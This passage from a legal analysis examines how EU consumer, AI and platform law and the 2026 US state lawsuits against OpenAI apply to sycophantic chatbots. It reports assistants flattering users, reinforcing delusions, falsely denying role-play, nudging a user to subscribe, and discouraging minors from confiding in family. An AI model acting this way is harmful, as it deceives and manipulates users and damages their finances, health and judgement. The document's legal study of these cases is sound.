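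A provider that wants its assistant to flatter people acts with purpose, but the evidence rarely shows this. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would accept deliberate design choices in place of intent. If developers train a chatbot to maximise the time people spend on it, and it succeeds by exploiting their emotional weaknesses, they call the harm "the successful execution of the design goal". This goes too far as a general rule, because people also spend time on a chatbot that is useful. The argument is much stronger against a provider that rewards its assistant for return visits, discovers that flattery is what increases them, and continues to reward it for them.

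Knowledge is easier to prove than intent. Ayres and Balkin cite an American rule that treats someone who knows a result is substantially certain as having intended it. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance. A provider that finds such a rate can expect about 90,000 sycophantic conversations in every million, but it doesn't know that any particular person will lose her savings. A carmaker likewise knows that some of its cars will kill people, and nobody says it intends the deaths. But Recital 29 doesn't require an intention to harm, so it matters more that the provider knows about the flattery.

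Large companies may also know things that no single employee does. As Gervais and Nay explain, American courts can find a company culpable based on its organisational knowledge. One team might know that a model agrees with almost anything, while another knows that thousands of users show signs of delusion. Together they know enough to see the danger, even if they have never shared what they know.

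Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It fits a company that releases a model despite warnings but has no figures on how the model behaves. Gervais and Nay would focus on the decision to release the model, because people made that decision. They add that deliberately refusing to investigate can count as knowledge. Their experiments tested whether AI agents keep pursuing a task when things go wrong, so they show little about flattery. But published sycophancy tests support the same argument by making a company's ignorance less plausible.

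OpenAI may have been reckless in releasing the April 2025 update, depending on whether the people who approved it knew what the company's specialists had been saying. After OpenAI published its own account of the dangers on 2 May, its state of mind is better described as knowledge.

A company's records can show whether it forgot to run a test or refused to run one. Georgetown Law's questions for companies include whether they have checked their training data for cases where the chatbot is rewarded for agreeing or flattering, and whether they collect data on how often it agrees with users. The answers would reflect badly on a company that tracks agreement as a measure of customer satisfaction but has never checked whether the customers were right.

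The risk must also be unjustifiable, which gives careful providers a defence. A provider could reasonably hesitate to use a prompt that makes its assistant colder towards people in distress, as happened with Gemini in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. It would have less excuse for ignoring the prompt in those tests that asked for both accuracy and warmth.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers should not be excused just because the exact path to a harm was new or obscure. That seems right for sycophancy, even if a company argues that nobody could have predicted how several training signals would interact. Anyone could have predicted that a model rewarded for approval might learn to flatter, though few people could have predicted exactly how OpenAI's training signals would interact in April 2025.

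Under the AI Act, a provider's degree of fault may matter most in setting the fine. Authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent (Article 99(7)), so a negligent provider can be fined less than one that broke the law deliberately. Fault matters more under statutes that require intent for a breach, as one in Texas does.

### Deployers, raters and users

A deployer may have the clearest purpose. Suppose a company that sells coffee machines puts an assistant on its website and instructs it to be enthusiastic about every café plan. The company wants people to open cafés so that they will buy its machines. That is an ordinary human purpose, whether a person or software writes the compliments.

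The maker of the underlying model may still bear responsibility. In paragraph 39 of the Guidelines, the European Commission expects each company to take the measures it is best placed to take, given its role and its control over the system. Providers should forbid banned uses in their contracts, and deployers should not bypass the provider's safeguards. Providers need not monitor everything their customers do, but they should act on any misuse they learn of.

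A more difficult case is a weight-loss app whose owner tells the assistant to be "warm and encouraging" and intends nothing more. The instruction leads the model to express approval to a user who has stopped eating. The owner was careless not to test the app, but the model's provider may have known from its own tests that requests for warmth produce agreement. Ayres and Balkin compare such companies to firms that make different parts of one product, each with duties that depend on its role. On that basis, the provider should warn its customers and make the model more robust, and the owner should test the app on the kinds of people who will use it.

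Private users can also set a persona, for example by telling an assistant to back them up whatever they say. Under paragraphs 34 and 35, someone who does this in a purely personal capacity has no duties as a deployer, but the provider still has its own. The request still matters because a person who asks for flattery is less likely to mistake it for an honest opinion. That protection may weaken if the instruction stays in the assistant's memory and the user forgets giving it.

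Blaming the raters would be unfair. They compare answers under instructions from the company or its contractor, and they don't know who will later rely on the model. Training can also greatly amplify their preference for agreement, and the company decides how strongly to train on it.

Users who click the thumbs-up button have even less responsibility. Each click has a tiny effect, and most people who like an answer aren't thinking about how their click will change the answers strangers get. A company also can't claim that the café owner consented to the flattery through her own clicks, since the model learned it mostly from other people's.

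The system itself can have an objective under paragraph 82, but it can't pay a fine. Gervais and Nay would use an AI's behaviour as evidence about the company behind it, without making the AI legally responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan reaches a similar conclusion from history in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through people whom legal authorities can find, question and replace. An assistant may have nobody in that role unless the law assigns it to the provider or deployer.

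### The case against asking about purpose

Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that the Act shouldn't mention purpose at all, because "purposefully" applies the criminal law's idea of a guilty mind to a statistical process. They fear that authorities will try to establish what a system intended instead of asking what outputs it produced and who configured it. They also think that talk of an AI's intentions helps companies shift blame onto something that can't bear it. They would replace the Act's wording with what they call "output-effect analysis".

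The criticism is right about the danger, because legal scholars such as Li and colleagues have read the Act as "linking manipulation exclusively to human intent", and a company's lawyers will read it the same way.

The usual reply is that a test based on effects doesn't require intent. Under paragraph 83 of the Guidelines, an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary for a breach. Some other laws against manipulation don't require intent either. According to Carroll and colleagues, manipulating financial markets has to be intentional to be unlawful in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

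This reply addresses the distortion of behaviour but not the word "purposefully", which describes the technique. Reading that word as "systematic" answers more of the criticism, because an authority can show a pattern by comparing outputs, without a theory of the model's intent. Dropping the word could make the ban too broad. Carroll and colleagues warn that a definition of manipulation without some notion of intent would cover accidents, such as a model that behaves manipulatively once while trying out different responses.

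Lasser-Chere and colleagues also want every output to be traceable to a named, accountable person. For an assistant that writes millions of replies a day, this could easily become a formality, with the same executive's name on all of them. Naming a person makes more sense for updates, because somebody decides to release each one, and a company can record who decided and which test results they had seen.

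## EU consumer and platform law

A sycophantic assistant can fall outside the AI Act's bans on manipulation because serious harm is unlikely, or because its technique is neither deceptive nor purposefully manipulative. The EU's main consumer law on sales methods, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, has no such conditions. It applies to small losses as well as large ones, and a business can break it unintentionally. But the Directive protects people only in their decisions as consumers, and many decisions people make after talking to an assistant are unrelated to buying anything.

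### Unfair practices under the 2005 Directive

The Directive covers commercial practices, meaning anything a business does that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the Directive, the current rules apply before, during and after a transaction. They also apply to businesses outside the EU that target EU consumers, as OpenAI does when it sells ChatGPT subscriptions in France.

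A practice can be unfair in three main ways. In each case, it must also be likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" (broadly, a decision about a product) that they would not otherwise have taken. The AI Act's idea of material distortion comes from this rule.

| Kind of practice | What an authority must show | How sycophancy might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | False information, a deceptive presentation or the omission of important facts | The assistant presents biased praise as honest feedback |
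| Aggressive | Harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs freedom of choice | The assistant plays on a lonely user's attachment to stop him cancelling |
| Contrary to professional diligence | Less skill and care than consumers can reasonably expect from an honest business in that field | The provider releases an update without testing it for sycophancy |

A commercial practice can be misleading even if nobody meant to mislead. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a customer the wrong end date for his billing period, and he ended up paying two companies at once. The Court of Justice held that one wrong answer to one customer can be a misleading practice, even if the error was unintentional and the customer could have found the right date himself. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), the Court had already held that an authority need not prove a lack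 of professional diligence if a practice is misleading. A provider therefore can't defend a misleading practice by arguing that training produced it or that the provider took every precaution.

However, the false information has to concern the product, including what it does and what results the buyer can expect. If ChatGPT tells a user that antibiotics cure flu, the claim is false but isn't about ChatGPT. An authority would have to argue that sycophancy misleads people about the assistant itself. For example, someone who asks for honest feedback and gets automatic praise is misled about what the assistant can do for him. The argument is stronger if the provider advertises the assistant as a candid adviser.

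A provider could also object that its assistant's answers are the product, not a practice connected with selling it. A dull novel isn't an unfair commercial practice, even if the publisher advertised it as gripping. But an assistant's answers also persuade people to keep using it, and that use has no fixed end, as reading a novel does. DSA Observatory (2026) proposes widening the definition of a commercial practice to include "digital commercial practices", covering all the designs and interactions that people meet online. Exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability would also become a breach of professional diligence. The proposal suggests that the objection has some force under the present text.

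The ban on aggressive practices fits ordinary flattery poorly. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer. In *Orange Polska* (2019), a courier waited while customers signed a phone contract, and the Court held that this wasn't aggressive in itself. It could become aggressive if the courier warned them that waiting would get them worse terms. Telling a user that his poems are wonderful puts no such pressure on him. However, the Directive does treat it as a sign of aggression when a business exploits a misfortune that it knows about and that is grave enough to impair someone's judgement. Michael Lines had told ChatGPT about his bipolar disorder, so a court would have to decide whether OpenAI knows what its software has stored.

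### The average consumer and the credulous one

In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair the decisions of even an average consumer, defined as reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. This makes it harder for a provider to argue that such a person discounts compliments from a chatbot. The case concerned an Italian bank that had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance, a practice the national competition authority considered aggressive. The Court also held that presenting two offers together isn't aggressive in all circumstances, so an authority still has to show that the particular practice is likely to distort behaviour.

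*Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025), a doctoral thesis, argues that EU law on manipulation rests on mistaken beliefs about human rationality. The ruling partly addresses this criticism. Authorities can now use evidence about biases, such as Rathje and colleagues' finding that people see a validating chatbot as unbiased, but they can't simply assume that a bias changed what people bought.

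The Directive also protects clearly identifiable groups who are especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, if the business could reasonably foresee this. The authority then judges the practice by its effect on an average member of the group. Including credulity is important because the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not protect credulous people as a group. The model trained in the experiments by Williams and colleagues targeted such users. However, it would be difficult to prove that they form a clearly identifiable group when only the model can detect them.

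### Subscribing because of flattery

Whether flattery can break the Directive depends mostly on what counts as a transactional decision. The definition includes decisions to buy, pay for or keep a product. *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) extended it to decisions directly related to a purchase. Italian supermarkets had advertised a laptop at a special price, and a customer who went to one of the shops found it wasn't available. The Court held that deciding to enter the shop was a transactional decision, so the advertisement could be misleading even if he bought nothing.

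Opening an app to ask about subscriptions is similar to entering a shop. Chatting for another hour on a free plan is less similar, because the user may never consider paying. The Commission's 2021 guidance nevertheless treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. The Digital Fairness Act would put this into law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes that change as consolidating an existing interpretation. The interpretation is sensible for services that earn money from people's time or data, but *Trento Sviluppo* doesn't settle whether continued use is a transactional decision.

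If continuing to use a chat assistant counts as a transactional decision, the evidence on sycophancy supports a claim under consumer law much better than one under the AI Act. Sycophancy's effect on drastic decisions is uncertain, but both the Stanford live chats and OpenAI's April 2025 trial suggest that flattery makes people more likely to return.

Suppose a retired teacher uses an assistant's free plan to get feedback on his novel. He asks for an honest opinion, and the assistant tells him that the chapters are ready for publishers. When he reaches the plan's limit, he subscribes for €20 a month and stays for a year. Subscribing is a transactional decision, and so is each decision not to cancel. His €240 loss would hardly count as significant harm under the AI Act, but the Directive has no minimum level of harm.

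*Canal Digital Danmark* (2016) helps the teacher a little. A Danish television company had split the price of a subscription into a prominent monthly charge and a less prominent six-monthly one. The Court held that this could mislead people if the emphasis made the offer look better than it was. So a business can mislead people through emphasis alone, without saying anything false. An assistant might do something similar if it praised the dialogue in the teacher's novel and didn't mention that the book has no plot. But the television company emphasised part of its own price, which is usually decisive for buyers, while the assistant's emphasis concerns the teacher's novel. He would have to show that the one-sided review gave him a false idea of how useful the assistant was.

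The provider's best defence is that people are allowed to pay for things they enjoy. A barber who compliments his customers probably gets more of them, and few people would call that unfair. If the teacher would have subscribed for the encouragement even knowing the praise was inflated, the flattery didn't distort his decision. A provider could test this by telling a random half of its free users that the assistant tends to overpraise their work. The authority's case would be weak if these users subscribed at the same rate as the rest, but a much lower rate would show that the provider's sales depend partly on a misunderstanding.

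### Acting on flattering advice

The café owner's case looks different because her worst decision was to sign a business lease, which she didn't do as a consumer. The landlord also had no connection with the assistant. The man who had been reading his girlfriend's messages bought nothing, and whether he apologises to her has little to do with the Directive's ideas of a product or economic behaviour.

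Advice falls within the Directive when the provider stands to gain from a purchase. If an assistant tells a keen home cook that she has professional talent and recommends a €900 set of knives, and the seller pays the provider a commission, the praise is part of the sales pitch, and an authority could treat it like flattery from a salesperson.

An authority could also base its case on the café owner's use of the assistant rather than on the lease. If she was using it privately to think about her future, her decisions to keep consulting it may count as transactional decisions, and the authority would not have to prove that the flattery led her to open a café. That could be enough to stop the practice, but it would not recover her savings. Although the Directive now entitles consumers harmed by unfair practices to remedies such as compensation, under national law she would still have to link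 her €60,000 loss to the practice. That makes her claim much harder than the teacher's claim for his €240.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. But an online platform is a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, like a social network. A private conversation with an assistant isn't spread to the public, and the Commission has put ChatGPT in another category.

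On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first time it had applied the DSA's strictest rules to an AI chatbot. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's reported figure was 159 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The designation did not make ChatGPT subject to Article 25's ban on manipulative interfaces, because that article doesn't apply to search engines.

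*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that the platform label might have suited OpenAI. Platforms generally have some protection from liability for what their users post, and calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were other people's content. The loss of Article 25 also matters less than it seems, because the article doesn't apply to practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. Those practices would include most cases in which flattery helps to sell a subscription.

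The designation brings two important duties. Under Article 34, OpenAI must assess the systemic risks that come from the service's design, algorithms and use. It must do this every year and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Under Article 35, it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as changing the service's design or testing and adapting its algorithms. The Commission's list of risks, as reported in The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), includes negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

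These duties could cover sycophancy without anyone proving a manipulative technique or a distorted decision. If they had applied in April 2025, OpenAI might have had to assess the danger of heavier flattery before releasing its update. It could have argued that the update was routine, which is how it treated the update at the time. The duties are also weaker than a ban because a provider that takes reasonable measures complies even if its assistant still flatters some people.

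OpenAI's duties almost certainly start in January 2027, though reports differ. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the company four months, "i.e. by January 2027", and the law firms Pinsent Masons (*ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*) and Slaughter and May (*ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*) give the same month. Stanciuc's article mentions both a four-month period and a deadline at the end of November, which is only three months after the designation.

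A bigger uncertainty is how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, citing Politico, reports that the designation largely excludes conversations. If someone asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, the DSA should apply, but it may not when the person goes on to discuss whom to vote for. On this reading, the worst exchanges in the Lines and Raine complaints would probably fall outside Articles 34 and 35, because neither user was searching for anything.

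The line between search and conversation is hard to draw in practice. Suppose the café owner asks whether her street can support another café. The assistant searches the web, finds that two have closed there since spring, and tells her that there is "a gap in the market waiting for you". The search is covered, and the flattery is in how the assistant presented the results. Excluding the flattery would be odd, since people use a search engine to get an answer. The duties also concern risks from the design of the service, and OpenAI doesn't offer the search function separately from the personality that presents its results. An authority could reasonably apply the duties to sycophancy in answers based on a search. Extending them to a conversation that involved no search would be much more ambitious.

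### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published the proposed Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and keep the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The new rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so they would probably not help anyone before 2028, even if Parliament and the Council agreed quickly.

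Article 10 would forbid any business to design or operate an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that this would close the gap the DSA left by binding only platforms. Article 10 would therefore apply to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini however the DSA classifies them. A provider could argue that "interface" refers to buttons and menus, not the text of a reply. But the DSA defines an interface as any software, including apps, and under that definition the way an app answers its users could well be part of how the provider operates it.

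Article 10 would come with a list of designs that are always unfair. According to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a summary of press reports on a leaked draft, the list had ten entries, including hidden prices, false claims of scarcity and making it harder to cancel than to sign up. Flattery was not on the list, but the Commission could add to it later without new legislation and might include sycophancy if the evidence improved.

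The leaked draft dealt more directly with emotional manipulation in its rules on addictive design. These would let users switch off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including AI features that simulate a personal relationship to prolong a conversation. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) describes the same kind of switch in the published proposal and gives endless scrolling as an example.

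A switch would do little against sycophancy. People who mistake flattery for objectivity have no reason to use the switch, and the users most attached to an assistant would be the least likely to do so. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises the proposal more generally in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* for leaving too much responsibility with users. The switch might also stop an assistant from acting like a friend without stopping it from overpraising a business plan.

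The proposal's new definition of vulnerability could matter more. Besides disability, age and credulity, it includes any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This might protect people who become psychotic for the first time or are badly shaken by a divorce. Both groups may fall outside the AI Act's second ban. The Commission could also investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and fine a business up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

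The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, sets a stricter rule for children. It would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that this applies to general chatbots as well as companion apps. It puts the duty on the provider instead of offering the child a setting to change. Roeingh asks how a provider can test for a dependency that may take months to develop. The experiments on sycophancy don't yet offer a good answer, since the longest lasted three weeks and used adults.

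### Whether the EU needs new rules

For a 2026 report, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and the European consumer organisation BEUC posed as vulnerable users to test three companion chatbots: Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. They found that Replika had strong safeguards but encouraged dependency, and that Character AI allowed deception and sexualised content. They conclude that current law leaves people exposed because the 2005 Directive rests on an outdated idea of how businesses influence consumers, and the AI Act's requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological damage.

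Their remedies go beyond the Commission's proposal. They want the AI Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harm even when there is no physical injury, and they want EU liability rules that make it easier for victims to prove their case. They also want the Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation outright, and to stop AI from posing as a licensed professional. BEUC still welcomed the Commission's proposal. Its director general, Agustín Reyna, called it a "much-needed tool", according to *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026).

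The report is right about proof but overstates the gap in the AI Act. The Guidelines make clear that the Act already covers psychological harm. The report's tests are also of limited use here because companion apps sell the relationship itself. For a general assistant, making claims easier to prove would probably help more than a new definition of harm, because the café owner's main difficulty is showing causation.

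The German government, however, objected in October 2026 that the need to turn the Directive into a regulation was not sufficiently proven, Eastmoney reports. It would rather amend the existing consumer directives. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, rejects the idea of addictive design altogether. ITIF (2026) argues that no clinical evidence shows that these features cause addiction, and that "excessive" use could also describe reading a good book. ITIF is right that "excessive" is vague, but sycophancy can mislead people without being addictive.

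The better argument for relying on existing law is that it already covers a great deal. The Commission's 2024 review concluded that the consumer directives remained relevant and necessary, although it also found gaps and legal uncertainty. The Directive does not require intent for misleading practices or set a threshold of harm, and after *Compass Banca* courts can consider what psychologists know about flattery when they apply it. A new law would add little for the teacher who bought a subscription except a stronger enforcer. The Directive is at best an indirect remedy for someone who never paid for anything and whose assistant encouraged a delusion, and the Digital Fairness Act would largely keep the Directive's focus on consumers' decisions.

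A national consumer authority could test the existing rules by checking whether an assistant praises manuscripts more when users present them as their own, and by asking the provider how many free users subscribed soon after receiving such praise. In coordinated cross-border cases, national law must set the maximum fine at 4% or more of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

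## The 2026 suits by US states against OpenAI

Every US state has a consumer protection law, usually much older than chatbots. In 2026 at least eleven states sued OpenAI, ten of them over what ChatGPT tells its users. The suits are at an early stage, so the states' accounts are still allegations. The states mostly use sycophancy as evidence for other claims, for example that OpenAI lied about safety, and rarely allege that sycophancy itself broke the law.

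### Deception and unfairness

Most of these laws are modeled on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Under it, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), Florida's courts use nearly the same test but also require that the deception be to the consumer's detriment.

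A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Florida also uses an older test, under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious.

Suppose the retired teacher who subscribed because an assistant overpraised his novel lived in Florida. He lost only about $240, but under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. The statement also says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. An unfairness claim is therefore weak if the flattery only inflates people's opinions of themselves, without costing them money or endangering their health.

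Neither test generally requires intent. That makes American consumer law easier to apply to sycophancy than the EU's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, since a state doesn't have to explain how training can have a purpose.

Intent can still affect what a state may recover. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, but "wilful" only means the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is closer to carelessness than to intent. If a court counted each of 10,000 misled subscribers as one violation, the maximum would be $100 million. Some statutes require more when the deception is an omission. Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, for example, covers leaving out a material fact if the business intended others to rely on the omission. A common-law fraud claim normally requires the company to have known that its statement was false, or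 not to have cared whether it was.

### The attorneys general's letter

Before the states sued, a group of state attorneys general (2025) wrote to the makers of the main chat assistants and several companion apps on 9 December 2025, warning them about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, from the Iowa Attorney General's Office, lists 42 signatories, including Iowa, the District of Columbia and three US territories.

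In their letter, the attorneys general treat sycophancy as a legal problem in itself. They call sycophantic outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that impair people's autonomy. They tell the companies that widely allowing such outputs may break state laws on defective products, warnings, children's privacy, and unfair or deceptive practices. They also suggest that some conversations may be criminal, because many states outlaw encouraging someone to commit a crime.

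The states' definition of a delusional output is far too broad. It covers anything false or likely to mislead, including "anthropomorphic outputs", so the sentence "I'm happy to help" might qualify. Their definition of sycophancy is better, and borrows phrases from OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update.

The letter asks for 16 changes, and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to them. They include:

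- testing for sycophancy before release, and recalling products when a company can't stop dangerous outputs
- keeping a warning on the same screen where people type
- separating decisions about safety from decisions about revenue
- training the people who rate answers
- telling users directly if they were exposed to potentially harmful sycophancy.

The last request would be hard to carry out. A company would have to decide which of millions of compliments were harmful, and telling a fragile person months later that an assistant had wrongly encouraged their delusion could itself upset them. Testing before release is much easier to justify, and OpenAI had already promised to do it.

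A company that has received a letter from prosecutors will find it harder to argue that it could not have known about the risk, although the letter doesn't change the law. This matters in Florida, where the test for wilfulness is whether the company could have known. The letter is less useful in the most serious private cases, because Michael Lines's crisis and Adam Raine's death came months before it.

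In the letter, the attorneys general also explain that giving human feedback too much influence in training can make a model more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". OpenAI will probably quote this sentence. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, signed the letter, and six months later he sued OpenAI and alleged that the sycophancy was deliberate.

### Two investigations

Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the FTC opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the effects of chatbots on children. The FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to answer questions about how they test their products and make money from engagement. It used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone. It does not appear to have published findings or brought a case from the inquiry, so how federal law treats flattery remains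 unsettled.

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, which are conducting their own investigation. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the subpoena requires records about advertising, health data and how the company keeps users engaged, and that its requests mention sycophancy by name.

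The public record doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI knew that flattery was bringing people back in the April 2025 trial, and wanted more of it. Internal messages and test results could show that, and so may matter more for sycophancy than any of the complaints so far.

### Florida's complaint

Florida sued several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. According to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the state alleges that the defendants aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Four of the ten counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

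The Florida Attorney General's Office devotes several pages to sycophancy, which it describes as a "feature" that OpenAI designed to manipulate users into longer conversations, "regardless of truth or safety". It argues that longer conversations give the company more training data and lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions.

Its best example is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school and came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern cryptography. ChatGPT told him he was expressing what advanced thinkers were "only beginning to whisper" and, when he asked, denied that it was role-playing. It also told him that he needed the paid version to develop the theory, and he subscribed immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered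 him in 91%.

Few cases connect flattery to a purchase so directly. A consumer court would have to decide only whether the praise was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about what he was paying for, not what caused Brooks's delusion. The example is weaker because Brooks lives in Canada, and Florida has to show a violation that affected people in Florida. OpenAI could also argue that no reasonable consumer would believe that a chatbot had helped him break the world's encryption. But Brooks acted reasonably in asking the chatbot several times whether the theory was real.

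The state's more general evidence is weaker. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". But "yes" is often the right answer, such as when someone asks whether a recipe will work with margarine. It also cites a study in which a researcher posed as a depressed teenager, and 90% of the time chatbots supported the teenager's plan to stay in her room for a month. That result is worrying, but the study tested several chatbots, so the figure does not show how ChatGPT alone would have answered.

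Florida's allegation that OpenAI planned the flattery is the least convincing part of its complaint. OpenAI's explanation, that several training signals combined badly, fits the research on how sycophancy arises, and Florida offers no internal document that contradicts it. The complaint also dates the feature to 2025 in one place but elsewhere links it to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Florida may not need the allegation, though, because a company that kept selling a flattering model after its own staff had warned about it "should have known", whether or not it planned the flattery.

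The complaint doesn't name sycophancy among the unlawful acts it alleges. The unfairness count includes failing to warn of dangers, releasing a product without adequate safety tests, and including features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use". Flattery could come under any of these. The deception count covers OpenAI's public statements, including that ChatGPT was safe, reliable and properly tested, as well as ChatGPT's appearance of having human feelings. A fourth consumer count, on collecting children's data without parental consent, is unrelated to flattery.

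So Florida uses sycophancy mainly to prove that ChatGPT was dangerous, that OpenAI profited from the danger and that its promises were false. This is a sensible strategy because an advertisement is short and public, and the state can compare it with how the product behaves. To prove that flattery is unlawful in itself, the state would have to persuade a judge to draw a line between encouragement and manipulation.

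### Promises that flattery can make false

Sycophancy is better evidence against some of OpenAI's promises than others. The statement that safety is core to OpenAI's mission is so vague that a court may treat it as puffery, the legal term for boasts that nobody relies on. Florida also cites the claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which is specific enough for a state to test. That claim is misleading if the protections disappear when a teenager insists that he is fine.

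Promises of reliability are an even better match. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in one's pocket. An assistant with an expert's knowledge is still an unreliable adviser if it drops the right answer when the user objects, because it fails when the user is mistaken and most needs advice. Florida's examples of unreliability are mostly invented court cases, bad tax advice and errors about the news. Tests like those by Sharma's and Tang's teams would show a failure that is harder for users to notice.

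OpenAI also reassured users about sycophancy itself. After the rollback in April 2025, it told them that the restored version gave "more balanced responses", but Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that this version was sycophantic too. Florida quotes the same announcement, but only as an admission that the update had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". A claim that the reassurance was deceptive might be stronger, because the reassurance concerned the fault at issue and came when people were deciding whether to trust ChatGPT again. OpenAI would answer that the restored version was more balanced than the one it replaced, which may well be true. A court would then ask what a reasonable user took the words to mean, and many users probably thought that the problem had been fixed.

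### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that large parts of the complaints are identical and that the same outside lawyers worked on all of them. All of the states except Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska had signed the letter of December 2025.

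The states' main charge is again that OpenAI promised safety without good grounds, and they make a parallel charge about its claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states present sycophancy and ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. This gives flattery a more precise role in the harm than it has in Florida's complaint. An agreeable reply to a harmless question may do no damage itself, but it can make a user more willing to follow bad medical advice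 later.

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer some support for this. People trusted a flattering model more after a single conversation, but the experiments did not test whether that trust carries over to dangerous advice on another subject. The states would need evidence that it does, or individual conversations in which it did.

Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act and has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Montana adds claims under its privacy law. Arizona challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. The state alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong conversations, including with minors, and that the chatbot sometimes discouraged them from confiding in their families. Of the eight suits, Arizona's comes closest to treating agreeableness itself as the legal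 wrong, although the headline of *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, is about deceiving people over ChatGPT's safety.

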